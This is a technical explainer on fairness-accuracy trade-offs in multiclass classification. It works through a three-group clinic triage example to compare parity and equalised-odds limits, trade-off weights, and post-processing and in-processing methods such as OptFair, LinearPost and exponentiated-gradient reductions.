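The perfect classifier meets a limit of 0.30, because groups A and C differ by 0.30 in their shares of both low-need and high-need labels. Relabelling a patient in A from low to high narrows both gaps. The clinic can reach 0.20 by relabelling 10% of group A this way, or 3.3% of all patients. It can reach 0.10 by also relabelling 10% of group C from high to low.

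Lowering the limit below 0.10 adds error twice as fast as lowering it from 0.30 to 0.10. At a limit of 0.10, each label goes to one group more often than to the other two: "low" to A, "medium" to B and "high" to C. Exchanging low and high labels no longer helps, because A and C also receive "medium" less often than B. To reach a limit of zero, the clinic has to move 10% of A from low to medium and another 10% of C from high to medium, so it relabels patients in two groups instead of one. The least error is (0.3 − α)/3 for limits between 0.10 and 0.30, and (0.4 − 2α)/3 below 0.10.

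*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) notes that a stricter fairness limit can never raise the best achievable accuracy. If classifiers can be randomised, each equal tightening of the limit also reduces that accuracy by at least as much as the one before. For each patient, the clinic could choose at random, with equal probability, between the best classifier for a limit of 0.30 and the best for 0.10. This mixture would have a violation of at most 0.20 and an error rate halfway between those of the two classifiers, so the lowest achievable error rate at a limit of 0.20 cannot be higher than that halfway value.

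The same least error can be reached with the mistakes spread differently across groups. At exact parity, the clinic could instead give every group a third of each label. The error would still be 13.3%, but some of B's patients would receive wrong labels too. The solution with the least error also depends on group sizes. If C made up more than half of all patients, that solution would be to give every group C's share of each label.

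The solution with the fewest mistakes is not necessarily the safest. When every group gets B's shares, 40% of C's high-need patients receive a less urgent label, and half of these are labelled "low need". If every group got C's shares, the error would rise to 16.7%, but every mistake would be overtriage, the milder kind.

### When parity costs nothing

Parity requires no loss of accuracy when the most accurate classifier already satisfies it. This happens if class probabilities have the same distribution in every group, because the same decision rule is then most accurate for every group and assigns each label at the same rate in each. When features determine the class exactly, as in the clinic, exact parity reduces accuracy unless every group has the same true share of each class.

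When classes are harder to predict, equal true shares are not enough. Xian and colleagues give an example with two groups, each with a third of its people in class 1 and the rest in class 2. In the first group, the features fully determine the class. In the second, they carry no information about it, so the most accurate choice is to predict class 2 for everyone. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts class 1 for a third of the first group and for nobody in the second.

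If the groups are the same size, this classifier has an error rate of 16.7%. The way to reach parity with the fewest added errors is to predict class 1 for a randomly chosen third of the group with uninformative features. For each member of that third, the chance of a mistake rises from one third to two thirds, which raises the overall error rate to 22.2%. The increase comes entirely from the difference between the groups in how well the features predict the class.

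Parity can also be achieved without reducing accuracy when the groups differ. In another of their examples, everyone in one group belongs to class 1, while each person in the other is equally likely to belong to either class. Both predictions are equally accurate for the second group, so predicting class 1 for everyone satisfies parity without any extra mistakes.

These conditions concern the recorded classes. If the records are biased, a classifier can lose measured accuracy without losing real accuracy.

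### Equalised odds can have a cost too

Equalised odds doesn't reduce accuracy if a classifier can predict every class perfectly, but it can reduce it substantially when prediction is imperfect. Suppose a clinic classifies patients as high-need or low-need using a test that flags 70% of high-need patients and 30% of low-need patients, regardless of age. The clinic has equal numbers of older and younger patients, and half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones have high need.

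For older patients, the most accurate rule is to follow the test, which is wrong 30% of the time. For younger patients, it is to label everyone "low need", because just 37% of those the test flags have high need. This rule is wrong 20% of the time. Together the two rules have an error rate of 25%, but they identify 70% of older high-need patients and none of the younger ones. The best classifier with equalised odds follows the test for everyone and has an error rate of 30%. Equalised odds therefore raises the error rate by 5 percentage points, even though the test works equally well for both groups.

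The most accurate classifier uses both the evidence and how common each class is in the group. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) uses this to derive conditions on the data under which that classifier already satisfies equal opportunity. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, prove an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier under a given limit on violations of equalized odds. They conclude that statistical differences between groups can fundamentally restrict accuracy.

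Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, reach a different conclusion. They estimate the best accuracy that a particular type of model could achieve at each limit on unfairness. As the limit tightens, accuracy falls noticeably under demographic parity but barely falls under equalised odds. They take this as a sign that the trade-off between equalised odds and accuracy is not inherent.

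Their method does not support such a strong conclusion. It searches for the group rates with the highest accuracy and requires only that neither overall accuracy nor any group's accuracy exceeds what ordinary training achieved. It does not check whether a classifier could produce those rates. In the quick-test example, it would accept a classifier that recognises 53% of high-need patients and 87% of low-need patients in both age groups. Such a classifier would be right for 70% of older and 80% of younger patients, so equalised odds would appear to require no loss of accuracy. But a rule based on the test can recognise at most 31% of high-need patients if it recognises 87% of low-need ones.

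When Wang, Gao and colleagues ignored which rates were attainable, their estimate of the best accuracy was close to 100% at every limit. Their full method adds conditions that gradually rule out unattainable rate matrices, using the statistician David Blackwell's work on when one source of information is more useful than another. It handles several classes and groups, and the classifier need not see the group. On two standard datasets, the best existing algorithms came close to the method's upper bound, which suggests that most of the accuracy they lost was unavoidable. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same data to remove sampling error from the comparison.

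Chai and colleagues' own classifiers did lose some accuracy. On the COMPAS data, their method reduced the equalised-odds violation from 0.39 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.9%. They also tested a problem with three classes, predicting whether people had used methamphetamine within the past year, longer ago or never. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.8% when they reduced the equalised-odds violation from 0.23 to 0.05, and to 66.5% when they reduced the parity violation from 0.26 to 0.06. Their definition of equalised odds for several classes compares only the diagonals of the rate matrices, so it corresponds to equal opportunity rather than full equalised odds. A better method might have lost less accuracy, so the smallest possible loss could be lower than these figures.

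Reducing one fairness violation can increase another. If the three-group clinic replaces the perfect classifier with one that achieves exact parity by giving every group B's shares, it correctly labels all of B's low-need patients but only 60% of A's. The largest difference between the groups' rate matrices so rises from 0 to 0.4.

Chai and colleagues measure the conflict between parity and equalised odds by finding the smallest parity violation for a given limit on the equalised-odds violation and a minimum accuracy. In their experiments, the conflict weakened as they lowered the minimum accuracy and disappeared once they allowed accuracy as low as that of a constant prediction, which meets both criteria automatically. They suggest judging a fairness method by how close it comes to the best available combination of the two violations, since it is unrealistic to expect both to be small.

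### The extra cost of not seeing the group

The figures for the three-group clinic assume an attribute-aware classifier. If the classifier is instead attribute-blind, and the features reveal each patient's need exactly but nothing more about their group, it must treat all patients with the same need alike. Any change to the labels of patients in A then also applies to patients with the same need in B and C, so the three groups always have the same rate matrix.

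| Fairness limit α | Least error, attribute-aware | Least error, attribute-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| 0 | 13.3% | 66.7% |

At exact parity, the blind classifier does no better than guessing. If the features revealed the group perfectly, though, a blind classifier could make the same predictions as the aware one and would lose no extra accuracy.

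Between these extremes, the best blind rule effectively guesses the group. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove this for numerical predictions, such as salaries, with two groups. The best prediction under parity depends on the expected outcome and on how strongly the person's features point to one group or the other. Features irrelevant to the outcome can therefore affect the prediction because they help identify the group. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirectly treating people differently by group, which blindness is meant to prevent.

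The blind rule can also change the order of people within a group. An aware rule for numerical predictions never needs to do this. If one candidate has a higher expected salary than another in the same group, the first candidate's corrected prediction is at least as high as the second's. The best blind rule can give the first candidate the lower prediction because their features are more typical of the other group.

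Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, calculated how much accuracy aware and blind classifiers must give up on simulated data with two classes and two groups, using equal opportunity as the criterion. Tightening the limit α on unfairness from 0.20 to 0.08 raised the lowest achievable error from 15.5% to 16.1% for an aware classifier and from 21.7% to 26.3% for a blind one. They also prove that the multiplier μ stays below 1 for aware classifiers however strict the limit, but can grow in proportion to 1/α for blind ones, so a very strict limit can drastically change a blind classifier's decisions.

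Fairness reduced accuracy so little on real census data that blindness added almost no further loss. Hou and Zhang predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and compared men with women. Their aware and blind classifiers both had error rates of 15.0% to 15.1% at every limit from 0.04 to 0.10. For problems with several classes, Zhang and colleagues derive the frontier explicitly and prove that their attribute-blind methods converge to it as the amount of data grows.

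Guaranteeing fairness with limited data means giving up more accuracy. A classifier that just meets the limit in one sample may exceed it in the population, so Hou and Zhang aim below the limit, by a margin chosen so that the classifier meets it with a probability of about 95%. In their simulation, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for adjustment, the aware classifier had an error rate of 18.3% at a limit of 0.08, 2.2 percentage points above the least possible. The blind classifier's error rate was 31.2%, 4.9 points above its minimum. A competing aware method had a slightly lower error rate, 17.9%, but its average violation was 0.11, which is over the limit.

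## What does a trade-off weight do, and how does it differ from a fairness limit?

The clinic's frontier lists the best available combinations of error and unfairness, and someone still has to pick one of them. With a trade-off weight, the designer adds the two quantities together and minimises the total. Hiranandani and colleagues write this combined cost as

$$\Psi = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij} R_{ij} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{g<h}\sum_{i \neq j} b^{gh}_{ij}\,|R^g_{ij} - R^h_{ij}|$$

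The first sum is the misclassification cost, where each error weight $a_{ij}$ sets how bad it is to label class $i$ as class $j$. The second sum is the weighted fairness violation, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Many sets of parameters rank classifiers identically. Multiplying Ψ by ten changes nothing, and a designer can double every violation weight and cancel the effect by lowering λ. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore fix the size of the weights:

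$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}^2} = 1, \qquad \sum_{g<h} \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(b^{gh}_{ij}\right)^2} = 1$$

Under this convention, a point of unfairness can count more than a point of error even when λ = 0.5. Suppose the clinic cares equally about all six kinds of mistake and all 18 gaps between groups. The first sum is then 1.22 times the error rate and the second is 2.45 times the mean gap, so one percentage point of mean gap counts as much as two points of error. With five equally common classes, it would count as much as four points of error.

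### The weight as an exchange rate

The same form works with other measures, so take the plain error rate and a single violation, and minimise (1 − λ) × error + λ × violation. A change that adds some error and removes some violation lowers the total only if

$$\frac{\text{error added}}{\text{violation removed}} < \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the most extra error the designer will accept to remove one unit of violation. At λ = 0.2 it is 0.25, so the designer would accept up to 2.5 percentage points of extra error to cut the violation by 10 points. For the same cut, the designer would accept up to 10 points of extra error at λ = 0.5 and up to 40 at λ = 0.8.

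In the clinic, with the largest gap in predicted shares as the violation and a classifier that sees the group, three classifiers matter:

| Classifier | Largest gap | Error | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.30 | 0 | **0.060** | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Best at limit 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.073 | **0.077** | 0.083 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.093 | **0.067** |

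Moving from the first classifier to the second adds a third of a unit of error for each unit of gap removed, which is worthwhile once λ passes 0.25. Moving from the second to the third adds two thirds of a unit of error for each unit of gap removed, which is worthwhile only when λ is above 0.40.

These switching points depend on how the clinic measures unfairness and in what units. If it uses the mean of the nine gaps, the same three classifiers have violations of 0.156, 0.067 and 0, and the switching points move to 0.43 and 0.50. At λ = 0.45, the clinic would choose exact parity if it used the largest gap and the middle classifier if it used the mean. If the clinic recorded the largest gap in percentage points but left error as a fraction, it would switch at about 0.003 and 0.007.

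A default weight of 0.5 is therefore not neutral. Fairlearn's GridSearch tool trains several models and selects the one with the lowest weighted sum of error rate and constraint violation, each weighted 0.5 by default. In the clinic, this default would select the classifier with exact parity if we measured violation by the largest gap. If we used the mean gap, that classifier would tie with the middle one.

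Useful weights can be far from 0.5. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), raising the weight on the training penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the demographic parity gap on US census data from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points, but raising it to 0.1 widened the gap again. A higher weight could not widen the gap if training exactly minimised the error plus the weighted gap, but the penalty is only a proxy for the gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) tests a weight-based method that required a search between 0.000001 and 10 to find the weight that gave each target gap.

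### How a limit implies a weight

To find the most accurate classifier under a fairness limit α, an optimiser can attach a multiplier μ to the limit and minimise

$$\text{error} + \mu\,(\text{violation} - \alpha)$$

For a given μ, μα is constant, so the optimiser minimises error + μ × violation. Dividing by 1 + μ gives the weighted form again, with λ = μ/(1 + μ). The multiplier is therefore the same exchange rate as before, μ = λ/(1 − λ). A designer who sets a weight chooses this exchange rate and accepts the resulting violation, while one who sets a limit chooses the allowed violation and accepts the resulting exchange rate.

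Weights and limits do not correspond one-to-one. In the clinic, μ is 1/3 for every limit between 0.10 and 0.30, and 2/3 for every limit below 0.10. Raising λ from 0.24 to 0.26 cuts the largest gap from 0.30 to 0.10 in one jump, and raising it further to 0.39 leaves the gap at 0.10. No weight selects only the classifier for a limit of 0.20, because at λ = 0.25 it ties with every other classifier on the frontier between gaps of 0.10 and 0.30. Changing the limit causes no such jumps, and tightening it from 0.21 to 0.20 adds a third of a percentage point of error. If the frontier curves smoothly, as it often does when class probabilities vary continuously, the gap also changes more smoothly with the weight.

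Limiting the largest gap limits every gap, and each of these limits has its own multiplier. When the limit is 0.20, only two of the clinic's nine gaps reach it, those between A and C in low-need and high-need labels. Their multipliers add up to 1/3, and the other seven multipliers are zero. The optimiser therefore determines which gaps to penalise, whereas a designer who weights the gaps separately has to decide this in advance.

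Each limit also applies in both directions, since a group can receive a label too often or too rarely. Zhang and colleagues give each direction a multiplier and subtract one from the other, so the result can be negative. They prove that, for randomised classifiers, the best multipliers give the same lowest error as the original limits.

### Why a weighted sum can miss part of the frontier

On a plot with violation on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical, classifiers with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards the origin until it just touches the set of attainable classifiers. If the frontier is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points, each point on it can be touched this way by a line of some slope. Where the frontier bulges away from the origin, the line always last touches the set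 at a point to one side of the bulge.

Randomised classifiers remove such bulges because a designer can mix any two classifiers at random, as in the clinic's mixture of the classifiers for limits of 0.30 and 0.10. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) shows that the mixture's table of true and predicted classes is the weighted average of the two original tables. The mixture therefore lies on or below the straight line between the two classifiers.

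Narasimhan and colleagues also show that the best classifier under a limit is generally a random mixture of a few deterministic ones. The mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are table entries on which the objective and the limits depend. If class probabilities vary continuously, two classifiers are enough.

Randomising can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two classes and two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group has identical features and a 75% chance of being positive. In the second group, half have a 50% chance and the other half have no chance. A deterministic classifier must treat everyone in the first group alike, so it can achieve parity only by giving everyone in both groups the same label, and it is wrong half the time.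 A randomised classifier can accept a random half of the first group and the half of the second group with a 50% chance, for an error rate of 37.5%. The lowest error rate without parity is 25%, so parity adds 12.5 percentage points with randomisation and 25 without it.

The drawback, as Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge, is that the same person can get different decisions on different occasions. In triage, two patients with identical records could get different urgency levels, which a hospital might find hard to defend.

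Randomising between classifiers guarantees a convex frontier only for some fairness measures. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains a proof for two classes that covers differences between groups but not the ratio of their acceptance rates. Suppose one classifier accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other, a ratio of 0.25, and a second accepts 20% of both, a ratio of 1. An even mixture of the two accepts 50% and 20%, so its ratio is 0.4, below the midpoint of 0.625. The difference in acceptance rates is 0.6 for the first classifier, 0 for the second and 0.3 for the mixture, which is the midpoint.

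Without randomisation, there may be a sensible compromise that no weight selects. Suppose the clinic must choose one of three finished models: the perfect classifier, the parity classifier, and a less efficient middle model with a gap of 0.10 and an error rate of 10%. At every λ, the middle model's total is 0.10, while the better of the other two has a total of 0.092 or less. No weight therefore selects the middle model, although a fairness limit of 0.10 does.

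*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which a weight never produces a compromise. The example minimises cos *x* while constraining sin *x*, with *x* between 0 and π/2. If these were error and violation, the frontier would be a quarter circle bulging away from the origin. A limit of 0.6 on the violation would give an error of 0.8. With a weight, any λ below 0.5 would give no error and a violation of 1, and any λ above 0.5 would give an error of 1 and no violation.

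Weighted sums can also miss part of the frontier with trained models. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) trained a small network to predict the forces on three robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of weights for the three tasks. The results clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks, and missed much of the frontier where it did fairly well on all three. The paper also proves that randomly mixing two networks makes the frontier convex, so a weighted sum can reach all of it.

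Ramirez and colleagues trained a two-class model that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of the models that met the requirement, the one closest to 70% had an accuracy of 74%. When the researchers replaced the fixed weight with a multiplier that adjusted during training, the model reached the 70% target with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

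### The Tchebycheff alternative

According to Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, almost all methods that build fairness into training minimise a weighted sum. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which replaces the sum with the larger of the two terms:

$$\max\{(1-\lambda) \times \text{error},\ \lambda \times \text{violation}\}$$

Points with the same value now form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach points on a bulging stretch of the frontier. Among the clinic's three finished models, at λ = 0.5, the perfect classifier scores 0.150, the parity classifier 0.067 and the middle model 0.050. The middle model has the lowest score for any λ between 0.25 and 0.57.

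On a continuous frontier, the minimum usually lies where the two terms are equal, so the weight now sets the ratio of error to violation, λ/(1 − λ), instead of acting as an exchange rate. To make this ratio meaningful, Wei and Niethammer first rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1. They also warn that evenly spaced values of λ tend to produce clumps of similar classifiers, so they use roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale.

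Taking the maximum also has a flaw, because it can rate two classifiers equally when one is plainly better. For example, if both have an error of 0.10 but their violations are 0.10 and 0.05, they tie at λ = 0.5. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, break such ties by choosing the option with the smallest sum. They use the method to balance unfairness in decisions against unfairness in their outcomes, and then pick the most valuable policy among the results.

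Tchebycheff weights can also be hard to interpret. *MESD* (2026) used them to select credit models by predictive performance, demographic parity and how fairly a model's explanations treat different subgroups. Weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 gave a parity gap of about 0.11 and an explanation disparity of 0.0001. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the parity gap fell to 0.02, but the explanation disparity rose to 0.0007, its worst value, even though its weight had more than doubled. One possible reason is scale, since a measure that varies only in the fourth decimal place has little influence unless it is rescaled. *MESD* used equal weights by default.

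### When to use which

Ramirez and colleagues recommend weights for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements. A limit is in the same units as the violation, so anyone can check whether a classifier meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a weight can relax the requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a limit fits poorly when no threshold is meaningful, because it draws a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable where the problem has none. Neither a weight nor a limit guarantees that the violation will be the same on new cases.

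If the clinic's classifier cannot use the group, reducing the largest gap from 0.30 to 0.10 adds 1.1 units of error per unit of gap removed, and reducing it from 0.10 to zero adds 4.4 per unit. At λ = 0.5, the clinic would then keep the perfect classifier and its gap of 0.30, whereas with access to the group it would choose exact parity. A limit of zero would produce parity in both cases, but the classifier without access to the group would make five times as many mistakes. A weight can therefore leave a large gap in place, which is risky when such a gap is unacceptable no matter how much error removing it would add. A limit is risky when nobody has checked how much error it adds.

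Designers can reduce the second risk by setting a limit and then looking at neighbouring points on the frontier. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) recommends this for showing stakeholders how much accuracy they would lose by making the classifier fairer. Removing the gap that remains at a limit of 0.10 would add 6.7 percentage points of error for the aware clinic and 44 for the blind clinic.

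## How are classifiers with a chosen balance built?

Once the clinic has chosen a weight or a limit, it needs a classifier that achieves that balance. **Post-processing** methods adjust the outputs of a finished model, while **in-processing** methods change how the model learns. Both can target the most accurate classifier under a fairness limit, because its form is known.

### Correcting the scores

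An ordinary classifier estimates how likely a person is to belong to each class and predicts the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best fair classifier needs one more step, which is to add a correction to each class's probability before picking the highest score. The correction depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. For demographic parity, when the classifier does not see the group, the score for class $i$ is

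$$s_i(x) = P(Y = i \mid x) + \sum_g \mu_{i,g}\left(1 - \frac{P(G = g \mid x)}{w_g}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the person's features, $P(Y = i \mid x)$ and $P(G = g \mid x)$ are their probabilities of belonging to class $i$ and group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the population. The multiplier $\mu_{i,g}$ is the weight on the gap between the share of group $g$ that receives label $i$ and the share of the whole population that does. It is positive if the group would otherwise receive the label too often, negative if it would receive it too rarely, and zero if the gap stays inside the limit.

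The bracket compares the person's probability of belonging to group $g$, $P(G = g \mid x)$, with the group's share of the population, $w_g$. If the features carry no information about the group, the two are equal and there is no correction. If the features make membership of the group twice as likely as average, the bracket is −1, and a positive multiplier lowers the score.

Suppose the clinic can only estimate need from its records, which do not include the group. Based on one patient's features, the chance of belonging to group A is 10%, to B 20% and to C 70%. Since each group is a third of all patients, the brackets are 0.7, 0.4 and −1.1. Group C tends to receive "high need" too often and "low need" too rarely, while the reverse is true of group A, so the multipliers might be as follows.

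| Class | Probability | Multipliers for A, B, C | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need | 0.25 | 0.05, 0, −0.05 | +0.09 | 0.34 |
| Medium need | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | **0.35** |
| High need | **0.40** | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.31 |

The prediction changes from high to medium need. A second patient with the same class probabilities, but a 70% chance of belonging to A and 10% to C, would score 0.49 for high need and keep that label. This is the indirect use of group membership that Divol and Gaucher found in blind rules.

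If the classifier does take the group as an input, each group probability becomes 1 or 0, and everyone in a group gets the same corrections. With these multipliers, the corrections for members of C would be −0.15 for high need and +0.15 for low need. If the first patient were known to belong to C, the classifier would label them low need.

Under equalised odds, the correction depends on how likely the person is to belong to each combination of group and true class. The clinic would need 27 multipliers instead of nine, and a five-level triage scale with ten groups would need 250 instead of 50.

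Yang, Huang and Chang derive a similar rule for several sensitive features in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, but only for two classes. Correcting the scores then means moving the threshold for a positive decision, and the best threshold differs from person to person. The designer can protect intersectional groups by giving each one its own multiplier, or protect each feature separately by giving every feature its own multipliers and adding up the corrections. For example, if the fairness limit for sex raises a person's threshold from 0.50 by 0.04 and the limit for race lowers it by 0.06, the final threshold is 0.48.

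Parity across two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands takes 11 multipliers if each attribute is protected separately and 40 if their intersections are protected. The rule also covers accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group, and limits on ratios.

The form of the rule is known, but its multipliers still have to be found. Yang, Huang and Chang searched a grid of values between −1 and 1, which is practical only for a few multipliers. With 20 candidate values for each, the clinic's nine multipliers would have 512 billion combinations.

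### Adjusting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues' framework, OptFair, finds the multipliers by a faster route. It first replaces the abrupt choice of the highest score with a smooth one, in which the classifier predicts class $i$ with probability

$$q_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The first patient's scores are 0.34 for low need, 0.35 for medium need and 0.31 for high need. At a temperature of 0.02, the classifier picks low need 35% of the time, medium need 57% and high need 8%. As τ approaches zero, it almost always picks medium need.

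The post-processing version of OptFair then works as follows.

1. The designer trains one model to estimate class probabilities and another to estimate a person's group from their features and true class.
2. The algorithm sets every multiplier to zero, computes everyone's prediction probabilities and measures the gap for each group and label.
3. It moves each multiplier in proportion to its gap, then pulls it back towards zero by an amount proportional to the fairness limit α.
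4. It recomputes the predictions and repeats until the multipliers settle.

Suppose group C's share of "high need" is 0.12 above the overall share, the limit is 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. The multiplier rises by 0.012 because of the gap and falls by 0.005 because of the limit, for a net rise of 0.007. With a gap of 0.03, the rise would be only 0.003, less than the fall of 0.005, so a multiplier at zero would stay there. The search minimises a convex function, so any local minimum is also the global one and the search cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

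Smoothing reduces accuracy somewhat. In Zhang and colleagues' bound on the extra error, it contributes at most the temperature τ times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, or 3.2 percentage points for five classes at τ = 0.02. Lowering the temperature shrinks this part, but the bound allows more error from imperfect probability estimates and limited data.

An earlier method, FairProjection, multiplies the probabilities instead of adding to them. Alghamdi and colleagues look for the class probabilities that meet the fairness limit while staying as close as possible to the original model's. If they measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the solution is

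$$q_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x)\,e^{v_i(x)}}{\sum_j p_j(x)\,e^{v_j(x)}}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the original probability and $v_i(x)$ combines the multipliers for all the constraints that affect this person and class. If the factors $e^{v_i(x)}$ for the first patient were 1.3, 1 and 0.8, the probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 would become about 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32 after rescaling. The most likely class would again change from high to medium need.

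Multiplicative and additive corrections differ most for unlikely classes. A factor of 1.3 raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.013, whereas adding 0.09 gives a score of 0.10. FairProjection uses multiplicative corrections, so it rarely predicts a class to which the original model gave a very low probability.

FairProjection limits differences between groups' average probabilities, which can leave larger differences in the final labels. Suppose everyone in one group has a 60% probability of high need, while in another group half have a probability of 100% and half have 20%. Both averages are 60%. But if the clinic gives each patient the most likely label, everyone in the first group gets "high need" and only half of the second group does. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, also point out that staying close to the original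 probabilities is a different goal from maximising accuracy.

The optimal-transport method of Xian, Yin and Zhao is designed to minimize errors. It finds the best transport plan for each group, then converts that plan into fixed offsets to the group's scores. For example, if a group needs more "medium" labels, the method raises its medium-need scores.

Offsets alone can overshoot when many people have identical scores. In the earlier example of borderline cases, the classifier should relabel only half of the patients whose probabilities are 0.5 for low need and 0.4 for medium. An offset just below 0.1 changes none of their labels, and one just above 0.1 changes them all. At exactly 0.1, low and medium need are tied for all of these patients.

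Xian and Zhao's later method, LinearPost, handles such ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each score. It also extends the offsets to classifiers that cannot see the group, to equal opportunity and equalised odds, and to overlapping groups. For each label $j$, it computes

$$\text{cost}_j(x) + \sum_g P(G = g \mid x)\,\delta_{j,g}$$

and picks the label with the lowest total. The cost is the expected loss from giving the person that label, and $\delta_{j,g}$ is group $g$'s offset. In the clinic, an offset for "high need" of 0.15 for C and −0.15 for A would add 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.09 to the first patient's cost. This is the same correction as in OptFair's formula.

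LinearPost finds the offsets by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum subject to limits on other sums. The program sets each person's chance of receiving each label to minimise the total cost. It requires each group's share of a label to lie within α/2 of a common centre. With eight groups, this takes eight comparisons per label, whereas comparing every pair of groups would take 28. LinearPost then calculates the offsets from the multipliers on these constraints. This stage uses estimated probabilities in place of recorded classes and groups, so a hospital could run it on recent patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

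When the classifier is blind, the method depends heavily on the group estimates. Xian and Zhao prove that the violation can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the error in those estimates, so they recommend calibrating the group model if the limit is strict. When a calibrated model gives people a 70% chance of belonging to C, about 70% of them do.

LinearPost may have to make one group's predictions worse to satisfy equalised odds. If a two-class model distinguishes the classes better in one group than in the other at every threshold, LinearPost adds more noise to the better-predicted group's scores until the two groups' error rates match.

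*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies LinearPost to closed language models, which users cannot retrain. On BiasBios, a multi-class dataset of biographies, the researchers required only equal true positive rates, because full equalised odds would have taken more computation. With 28 classes, equalised odds involves 784 rates per group instead of 28. They justified the shortcut by noting that differences in true positive rates accounted for most of the violation of equalised odds.

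### Training against a set of prices

In-processing can be set up as a game between two algorithms, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that puts prices on unfairness. Alekh Agarwal and co-authors introduced this approach in 2018. They called it "reductions" because it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe how it works:

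1. The auditor sets a price on each fairness constraint.
2. The learner converts the prices into weights on the training examples and trains a classifier that minimises error plus the priced violations.
3. The auditor measures the new classifier's violations and raises the prices of the constraints that it violates most.
4. The game ends when neither side could improve its result by much. The final classifier picks at random from those trained along the way.

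The prices are the multipliers μ. For constraint $c$, the auditor uses

$$\mu_c = \frac{B\,e^{\theta_c}}{1 + \sum_d e^{\theta_d}}$$

where $B$ is a budget that caps the sum of the prices. After each round, $\theta_c$ changes by the learning rate times the difference between the violation and the tolerance. Suppose there are two constraints, the budget is 20 and the learning rate is 2. Both prices start at 6.7. If the first classifier has violations of 0.30 and 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.05, the prices become 9.0 and 5.5, so the next classifier has more reason to reduce the larger violation.

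The budget can also be set from a trade-off weight λ. If the tolerance is zero and the budget is λ/(1 − λ), the auditor maximises the penalty by putting the whole budget on the largest gap. The learner then minimises error + λ/(1 − λ) × largest gap, which is the weighted objective rescaled. A weight of 0.3 gives a budget of 0.43. The budget of 20 that Boubekraoui and colleagues use corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, so in practice it enforces the tolerance almost as a strict limit.

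The Generalised Exponentiated Gradient (GEG) method of Boubekraoui and colleagues extends the original two-class method to more classes and can enforce parity and equalised odds together. For each training example, it gives the true class a weight of +1 and every other class −1, then adds the fairness terms, each multiplied by its penalty. It relabels the example with the highest-weighted class and retrains the model.

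This step discards information about how close an example's weights are. Suppose the weights for low, medium and high need are 0.4, 0.1 and −1.2. GEG relabels the example as low need, although medium need was almost as good. It also gives the example an importance of 1.2 before rescaling, because it uses the largest absolute weight. The learner would therefore treat a narrow preference for low need as a strong one.

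Under GEG's convergence guarantee, the distance from the best solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. But the guarantee assumes the learner finds nearly the best classifier for the current penalties in each round. The relabelling could make that harder with three or more classes.

OptFair's in-processing version keeps all the weights. For someone in group $g$ with true class $y$, its training loss is

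$$-\sum_i M^g_{yi} \log f_i(x)$$

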